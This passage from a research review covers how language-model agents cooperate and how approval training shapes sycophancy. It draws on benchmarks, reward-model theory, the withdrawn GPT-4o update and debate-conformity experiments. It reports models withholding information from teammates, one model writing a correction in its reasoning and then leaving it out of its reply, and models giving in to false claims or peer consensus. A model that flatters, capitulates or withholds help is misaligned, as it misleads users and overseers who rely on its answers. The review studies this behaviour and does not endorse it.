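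On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. Relic made up for the loss from pairing, but a lead of two tasks is too small to show that the pair was better than one agent. Du and colleagues judged 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks to be broken and left them out of their main score. This makes the benchmark's absolute pass rates somewhat less reliable, but single agents and pairs attempted the same tasks.

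Adding a second agent improves performance more easily when it can share the work without the agents having to merge their results. In *MECoBench* (2026), which places agents in simulated physical environments, most models did better with an optional second agent, and weak and mid-level models gained the most. When tasks required collaboration, models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs, but InternVL3.5 did well alone and struggled with a partner.

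### When helping brings no reward

All of these tasks gave the agents a common goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested a weaker incentive. Agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, but sharing information didn't affect their own payoffs. More capable models weren't reliably more helpful. To separate inability from unwillingness, the researchers automated the sharing. Several widely used models then performed almost perfectly, so they had understood the task and had been withholding information. A small bonus for sharing largely solved the problem in those models, while models that lacked the skill needed step-by-step protocols.

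In a social dilemma, helping has a cost. An early test with language models, GovSim (2024), asked groups of agents to share a resource such as a fishery without exhausting it, and no model of the time exceeded a 54% survival rate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models, some of them newer, on four dilemmas, including this version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
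|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the agents played once, with no way to reward or punish each other, the recent models consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. This was the right choice under their instructions to pursue their own payoffs, because defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whatever the other agent does.

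The next experiments kept the same models and changed the game. In one version, agents could sign contracts that made payments between them depend on their actions. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other agent 2. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, while cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel. A selfish agent therefore earns more by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

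Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose one agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the partner earns 2 / (1 − δ) on average by always cooperating and 3 + δ / (1 − δ) by always defecting. Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when δ ≥ 0.5.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

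| Change to the game | How it can support cooperation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same partner can retaliate later | 0.587 |
| Reputation | New partners see an agent's past behaviour | 0.321 |
| Reputation with longer histories | New partners also see how the agent's earlier partners had behaved | 0.227 |
| Mediation | A third party can cooperate on the agents' behalf only if they all delegate to it | 0.695 |
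| Contracts | Payments depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

In theory, all of these changes can sustain cooperation among perfectly rational agents, but the models did much better with some than with others, and more information about reputations made them do worse. Tewolde suggests this is because a contract states the new incentives outright, while models have to interpret a history. The ranking may also depend on how the changes were implemented, since the agents could propose and vote on contracts and mediators but had no comparable way to agree on what counted as a good reputation.

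In another simulation, models that earned more became more common in the population. With no change to the game, the score fell to 0.021, because selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose above 0.99. Pressure to earn more thus favoured cooperation once the rules rewarded cooperation. This matters for training because reinforcement learning also favours behaviour that earns more.

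A related preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examines a weaker kind of support for cooperation, in which agents learn only how similar they are. Similarity can matter to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. With the payoffs above, if the partner makes the same choice with probability q, the agent expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when q is above 0.75, and two copies of one model might well exceed that threshold.

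Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when told that they were similar. But they responded to random numbers much as they did to scores from meaningful tests, and they tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An agent that trusts a meaningless score can cooperate with a partner that defects, and it then earns nothing.

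## When does training for approval reward agreement over correctness?

In the puzzle experiments, agents often accepted a partner's wrong answer too readily. One suspected cause is training for approval, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Most research on this examines one model's sycophancy toward one human user, so it is only indirect evidence about teams of agents. This research suggests that training for approval increases agreement with false beliefs on some prompts and reduces it on others.

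### The original evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, argued that human feedback was partly responsible for sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

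The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the response they preferred. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal, and no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

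The reward model behind Claude 2 had similarly mixed tendencies. On a set of 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts and the corrections included no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

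Optimising against this reward model sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their suggested answers. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

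### From comparisons to reward scores

Shapira and colleagues explain how the same kind of training can favor either agreement or correction. The first of the two stages in their account concerns how a reward model learns from comparisons. When a user states a false belief, a response can agree with the user or correct them. A rater's choice between two agreeing responses doesn't show whether the rater prefers agreement to correction, so the comparisons that matter are those between an agreeing response and a correcting one.

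Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data. Then

average score of agreement − average score of correction = average of log[ P / (1 − P) ]

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response, and the average on the right covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If P is about 62% for every pair, agreement scores 0.5 higher.

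Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still score lower on average. The difference in score is log[P / (1 − P)], where P is the probability that the agreeing response wins. This has no limit as P approaches 0 or 1, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.09 lower than that of correction.

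Real preferences may not fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still scores higher on average if raters' bias towards it is large relative to the reward model's error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any average bias above 0.22 is enough. A steady 55.5% preference for agreement would produce a bias of roughly that size.

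### From reward scores to behaviour

The second stage is optimisation. As described earlier, RLHF ideally multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales. Shapira and colleagues define β as the strength of optimisation, the reciprocal of the β used earlier in this account, so the multiplier is exp(βr). The resulting change in the probability of agreement is

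Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of exp(βr). Both the covariance and the average are taken over responses from the starting policy, which is the model before training. Since Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when A is positively correlated with the weight exp(βr) across those responses.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time. Agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.5, and β is 2.

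| Response | Starting probability | Score | Weight, exp(2r) | Probability × weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

A modest difference in score has made the minority response the majority one. With β = 10, the model would agree about 98% of the time.

Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every agreeing response makes the two scores equal, so agreement stays at 30%. In general, the penalty that just prevents an increase is

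λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, so it disturbs the rest of what the model learned as little as possible. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect, during training, that the user's belief is false and that the response endorses it. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

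If a model is already certain, the same rewards hardly move it. With two groups of responses, the change in agreement equals

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of agreement. A model that agrees 1% of the time ends up at 2.7% under the rewards in the table, a rise of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the model that started at 30%. In both cases the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 2.7, but that makes little difference when the odds are close to zero.

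In the table, every response in a group has the same score. When scores vary within a group, stronger optimisation can make agreement less common instead of more common. Suppose agreement always scores 1, nine in ten corrections are dull and score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Raters prefer agreement in 67% of comparisons, and agreement has the higher average score. If 30% of responses agree before training, weak optimisation (β = 0.5) raises that share to 34%. Stronger optimisation (β = 2) lowers it to 7%, because most of the probability moves to the excellent corrections.

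The fawning response in the earlier example has the opposite effect. If all corrections receive the same score, very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement, but with β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At that strength, the policy has largely dropped the fawning response and kept the agreeing responses that raters liked. The average score therefore predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring responses in each group matter more.

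### How often does agreement score higher?

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to correct it. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

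The three reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so training a model to maximise these scores should make it less sycophantic.

The test of this prediction used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Much like training, this favours high-scoring responses, but it doesn't change the model's weights. It multiplies a response's starting probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the probability that another response scores no higher. With N = 8, the multiplier is 8 for a response with the top score and about 0.06 for one with the median score.

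The prompts were divided by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and answers were then sampled from a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As the number of answers sampled per prompt increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic where correction had. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap matters, since the answers came from a different model than the one used to measure the gap.

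A version of the Llama 3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point over the full set of prompts, even though correction scored higher on most prompts. This is possible because the overall change also depends on the size of the score gap on each prompt and how unsure the model was to begin with, so large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases elsewhere. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

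The theory assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. In the experiment, instructions to support or correct the user can change a response's tone as well as its position, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for encouraging prose. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as an example in the paper where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

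Shapira and colleagues also didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but that work didn't test whether Shapira and colleagues' smaller penalty preserves more of what a model gains from RLHF.

### Do people prefer agreement when the user is wrong?

Training for approval rewards agreement over correctness only if raters favour agreement even when it is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three public datasets, including hh-rlhf. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the alternative.

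| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, more minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

On average, people slightly preferred agreement, often most strongly where the user was right. This weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But the preference varied widely between datasets. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the preference for agreement was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

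Chatbot Arena's gap may be large because its voters choose between answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt will favour agreement more because they may share the mistaken belief. The moral claims fit this conjecture, but the gap over all claims is larger in hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers judged the responses as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the conjecture remains open. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the datasets to see whether these gaps changed behaviour.

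### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

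The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

To illustrate how this could happen, suppose hypothetically that the primary reward scores correction 0.5 above agreement, while the ratings reward scores agreement 1.0 above correction. If ratings make up a quarter of the total, correction leads by 0.125. If they make up half, agreement leads by 0.25, even though neither reward has changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the episode is consistent with the theory of Shapira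 and colleagues but can't confirm it.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. In a trial with a small number of users, the ratings and other signals looked positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific sycophancy test for deciding on a release, and it released the model based on the users' response. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

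Developers can also use rewards to discourage sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-5's system card, a document published with the model, describes such a reward.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Sycophancy has almost disappeared on some older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the tests from Sharma and colleagues on small and mid-sized recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. The sycophancy rate was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy.

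Models differ widely in newer single-message tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, more than 3,000 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user raised every model's rate when the description matched the person asking, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

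Persistent disagreement is much harder for models to withstand. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never conceded and brought up a new argument on every turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions rested on false factual claims and another on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype.

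| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model got wrong in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which could have biased its own result, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue the same point for 25 turns, but the rates were already substantial after five turns.

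Ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. In the analysed cases where a model's reasoning was readable, the correct position still appeared there 50% to 89% of the time. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors actually detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. In its reasoning, it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one.

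Tang and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, before and after the later stages of training. On the stereotype questions, the earlier version gave in 8% of the time, the instruction-trained version 44%, and the version trained to reason 62%. This is weak evidence that later training increases sycophancy, because the earlier version often produced repetitive replies that didn't engage with the user. The later training also taught much more than how to win approval, so approval may not explain the increase.

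Trying to make models firmer can also make them less supportive. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) scored sycophancy separately from whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings. In conversations with five messages per side, the eight widely used models tested tended to give in to pressure or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The scenarios were deliberately difficult. The researchers built two versions of each and, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed only one, kept the version it failed.

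### When the rater is another model

The theorems also apply when a language model makes the comparisons, in which case P is the probability that the model prefers the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues suggest that written rules or supervision by models could avoid human raters' biases, but a model judge can have a similar bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained with GRPO. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness. For each value, Claude Opus wrote two sets of scoring instructions for the judge, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but Claude's instructions for social harmony were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

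After 1,000 training steps, models trained under the emphasising instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under the opposite instructions and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference of about 3 percentage points was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. Among 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions, so the wording of the instructions mattered more than having a model as judge.

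The judge in that experiment was an outside observer with no task of its own, so extending the result to a working partner is an inference. If one agent scores another's messages and gives higher scores to those that agree with its own claims, training on the scores should make the second agent more agreeable, particularly on questions where the second agent is unsure. Using a copy of the same model as the rater might not help, because the copy could make the same mistake and therefore score a wrong answer highly.

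A partner might instead prefer corrections if its own reward depends on the result. In the Jinja2 case, an agent that rated its partner's status message only after the merged program failed would have reason to give that message a low rating.

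## Do models defer to one another, and is approval training the cause?

Agents that debate a question often abandon correct answers when their peers disagree. Many researchers suspect that RLHF is the cause, reasoning that a model rewarded for agreeing with people will also agree with other models. Several experiments document this behavior, but the evidence that RLHF causes it is much weaker.

### Voting before and after a debate

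If debate works, a team should vote more accurately after its agents have read each other's reasoning. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this with every team of three that can be drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems), with 100 questions from each and five runs. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate for six of the ten teams.

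| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
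| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Results may be better on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, because an agent can check a peer's arithmetic line by line, although the team of three Llama agents did worse there too. The paper emphasises that debate can lower accuracy even when strong models outnumber weak ones. This is true of the averages, but teams with at least two copies of GPT-4o-mini never lost more than 2.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. All the losses above 3 points came from teams with one copy or none.

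Individual agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether agents were putting agreement ahead of accuracy by telling them that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it increased them. One explanation is that the agents treated their peers' answers as correct, which would lead them to follow their peers whether they were aiming for agreement or accuracy. But the payoff was only described in the prompt and didn't change any weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether training agents on correctness would help.

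### Debaters and judges

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job in the debate. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, while the judge, which picks the winning answer, is sycophantic if it endorses a mistaken argument because it is polished or confident. Experimenters can't directly observe whether an agent agrees for the sake of harmony, so "conformity," which implies no motive, is the safer word for what these studies measure.

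The researchers tested Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They analyzed questions where the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. Without a judge, pairs of agents failed to agree on the right answer in 55% to 86% of these cases. With a Qwen judge, the final answer was wrong in 36% to 46%. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because a pair that keeps disagreeing counts as a failure even if neither agent has conformed, whereas a judge has to choose an answer. In teams of three, using a judge had no clear advantage on this measure (failure rates were 31% to 59% with a judge and 27% to 52% without).

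The results are more favourable to debate than the abstract, which says that sycophancy yields lower accuracy than a single agent. Every team with a judge scored higher than the better of its debating models did alone. For example, two Qwen debaters with a Qwen judge reached 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one Qwen agent. Without a judge, seven of the 14 results fell below the single agent, five of them in teams of two. But the single agent answered only once, while the teams debated for five rounds, so the gains could come from extra computation.

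Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, debaters with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). For judges, the correlation between echoing and wrong verdicts was 0.64. The debaters' correlation is less impressive because its two measures overlap by design. The instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their answers to match others.

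A more direct test used system prompts to vary how agreeable each agent was, in eight steps from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent and a Llama agent together scored between 79.0% and 82.1% and did best when both were troublemakers. All of these pairs scored below the 85.5% that one Qwen agent scored alone. Either the prompts didn't remove the deference or something else was also lowering the pairs' accuracy. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way barely affected accuracy.

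### Debating compared with revising alone

In a debate, an agent gets both a second chance at the question and a look at its peers' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates the effects of the two in an experiment with teams of ten copies of one model, run for three rounds. In one condition, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising. In another, called self-correction, each agent got the same instructions and its own previous answer but nothing from its peers. In both conditions, the most common final answer became the team's answer.

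The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with large, unusual ones, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and questions | One agent, one attempt | Ten agents, debate | Ten agents, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
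| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MMLU | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant, and debate used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's accuracy more than doubled with debate but rose slightly more with self-correction, so comparing only the first two columns overstates the benefit of debate. Qwen agents also did better on GSM-Hard after reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading their peers' reasoning about the problem they were solving.

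The most extreme result was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where agents holding a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time. In 56% of the problems that the team solved by self-correction but not by debate, most of the debaters had started with the right answer. Conformity may not explain all of this loss. The agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn on the maths problems. In a pilot on the hard MMLU questions, the same limit made 82% of Ministral's answers invalid, because it wrote longer replies after reading its peers' reasoning and these were cut off. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for the MMLU questions but not for the maths problems.

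On the hard MMLU questions, debating Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their correct answers between rounds and fixed 18.9% of their wrong ones. These rates apply to different numbers of answers, so the higher rate of fixing doesn't necessarily mean a net gain. If 60 out of 100 answers are correct, the agents lose about 7.7 correct answers and gain about 7.6. The paper infers that the vote cancelled out the individual agents' gains, but in this example they would have made no net gain.

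The paper measures sycophancy by how often an agent gives the answer that was most common among its peers in the previous round. For Qwen on hard MMLU, this was 85.5%, but the figure also counts agents that follow a correct majority. Qwen agents that never saw each other's work still agreed with the team's most common answer 81.7% of the time, compared with 90.1% after debate. The lower accuracy is better evidence of harm. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine didn't help much. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents still gave the most common answer 69% of the time, down from 73%, and were no more accurate than with self-correction.

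### Three wrong peers against one model

In a real debate, it is hard to tell whether an agent that answered correctly knew the answer or guessed. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) therefore chose 400 humanities questions from MMLU to which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the right answer with a probability above 80%. They then asked three other models to argue persuasively for one particular wrong answer to each question, and added these arguments to the question. The table shows how often Llama switched to that answer.

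| What the prompt added | Switched |
|---|---|
| A user aggressively insisting on the wrong answer | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed arguments for it | 35.75% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% |
| Three named models' arguments, plus that line | 75.75% |
| The same, with deliberately weak arguments | 30.25% |
| The named models' strong arguments, presented as Llama's own earlier turns | 97.75% |
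| The same arguments, presented as output from a tool | 98.0% |

The statement of consensus had more effect than the names. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap between three peers and one user either, because padding the user's message to the same length raised its rate only to 45.5%.

These rates come from Llama's internal activations rather than its written answers. The researchers ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter, and compared the activations at that point with the typical activations for each letter on the unaltered questions. They counted a switch when the activations were closer to those for the wrong letter than to those for the right one. The model had no chance to reason before answering. In a related test with four wrong peers, removing the forced ending and recalibrating lowered the rate from 80.25% to 68.0%, and the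 method then registered switches on 8.25% of questions even when all four peers were right. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

Some models respond differently from Llama. Mistral 7B changed its answer in response to the three named peers on 87% of the questions it could answer correctly, compared with 15% for Gemma 2 9B and 8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma changed its answer far more often in response to an insistent user (51%) than to the peers.

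Llama switched far less often when one of the three peers argued for the right answer. Its switching rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25% in the ordinary format, from 97.75% to 24.5% when the arguments appeared as Llama's own turns, and from 97.75% to 44.25% when they appeared as tool output. A dissenter that gave no argument, and only said that it disagreed and that the answer was, say, D, still produced 80% to 90% of the effect.

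The dissenter in this experiment both breaks the consensus and puts the correct answer into the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Llama could also already answer these questions correctly, and a dissenter might help much less on questions the model couldn't answer well on its own. A team can't appoint a correct dissenter without knowing the correct answer, and an agent assigned to disagree every time would sometimes argue against it. That risk may be modest on familiar questions, since one wrong peer among four rarely changed Llama's answer.

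The format also affects how many wrong peers it takes to switch Llama's answer. When four peers appeared in an ordinary user message, Llama switched 12.75% of the time if three were wrong and 80.25% of the time if all four were. When the same text appeared as Llama's own earlier turns, three wrong peers switched it 60.25% of the time. Developers who paste other agents' messages into a model's own turns may be unintentionally making it more conformist.

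Warning the model about its peers helped, whereas the payoff instructions that Wynn and colleagues used did not. Telling Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said, and to verify them, cut its switching rate from 75.75% to 10.75%. But the same warning reduced switching only from 64% to 50% when the prompt merely stated the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone.

### Did RLHF cause it?

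If RLHF created this deference, a model that has never been through RLHF shouldn't show it. Kumarappan and Mujoo therefore compared instruction-tuned models with their base models, trained only to predict the next token. They used four model families and three kinds of peer pressure. On questions that both versions knew, the base model switched its answer at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The table shows two of the three kinds of pressure and covers all the questions that each version knew, so the two versions' question sets differ somewhat.

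| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, tuned | As own turns, base | As own turns, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 75.75% | 100% | 97.75% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

This is good evidence that RLHF isn't necessary for the behaviour. The estimated layer at which the wrong answer overtakes the right one was also nearly the same before and after tuning, at layer 17 or 18 in both versions of Llama and layer 10 in both versions of Gemma. Tuning therefore seems to have adjusted a process that was already there.

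The base models may have switched for a different reason, however. A base model continues a document plausibly. If three sources in the document give A as the answer, and the text breaks off at "The correct answer is (", then A is a natural continuation whatever the model has learned about Kant. It isn't clear that this counts as deference, even though the activations look similar.

The paper also concludes from its test that the RLHF explanation is "largely wrong". Its comparison can't establish that, because tuning also includes the training on example answers that usually precedes RLHF. Suppose a base model switches on 70% of questions, training on examples reduces this to 30%, and RLHF with a biased reward raises it to 40%. The finished model would switch less than the base model even though RLHF had increased switching. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem of Shapira and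 colleagues, in which RLHF amplifies a tendency that the model already has when the reward favours it.

The two lines of research also concern different kinds of pressure. Raters who reward agreement usually reward agreement with a user's belief, not with three other models' answers to an exam question. The comparison of base and tuned models didn't include the insistent user, the condition closest to ordinary sycophancy. When Tang and colleagues had a simulated user argue for a stereotype, Olmo 3 capitulated more after the later stages of training. Both findings could be right if tuning makes a model more deferential to users and less deferential to text that reports a consensus.

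A cleaner test would measure conformity in the same model before and after the RLHF step alone, using the same questions and pressure from both peers and users. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think that conformity predates RLHF in these small models, and that RLHF could increase it, reduce it or barely change it, depending on the model and the reward.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

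An agent that never changed its answers would gain nothing from its peers. How much an agent should defer to its peers depends on how reliable they are and whether their errors are independent.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. An agent believes with probability c that its own answer is right, and three peers all choose the other one. If each peer is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest, the odds in favour of the peers' answer are

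(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (1 − c) / c ≈ 12.7 × (1 − c) / c

An agent that was 80% sure of its answer before seeing its peers' answer should switch, because the peers now have a 76% chance of being right. It should keep its answer only if it was more than about 93% sure. By this standard, some of the switching in the experiment with three wrong peers may have been sensible, since Llama couldn't know that the experimenters had chosen the peers' answer.

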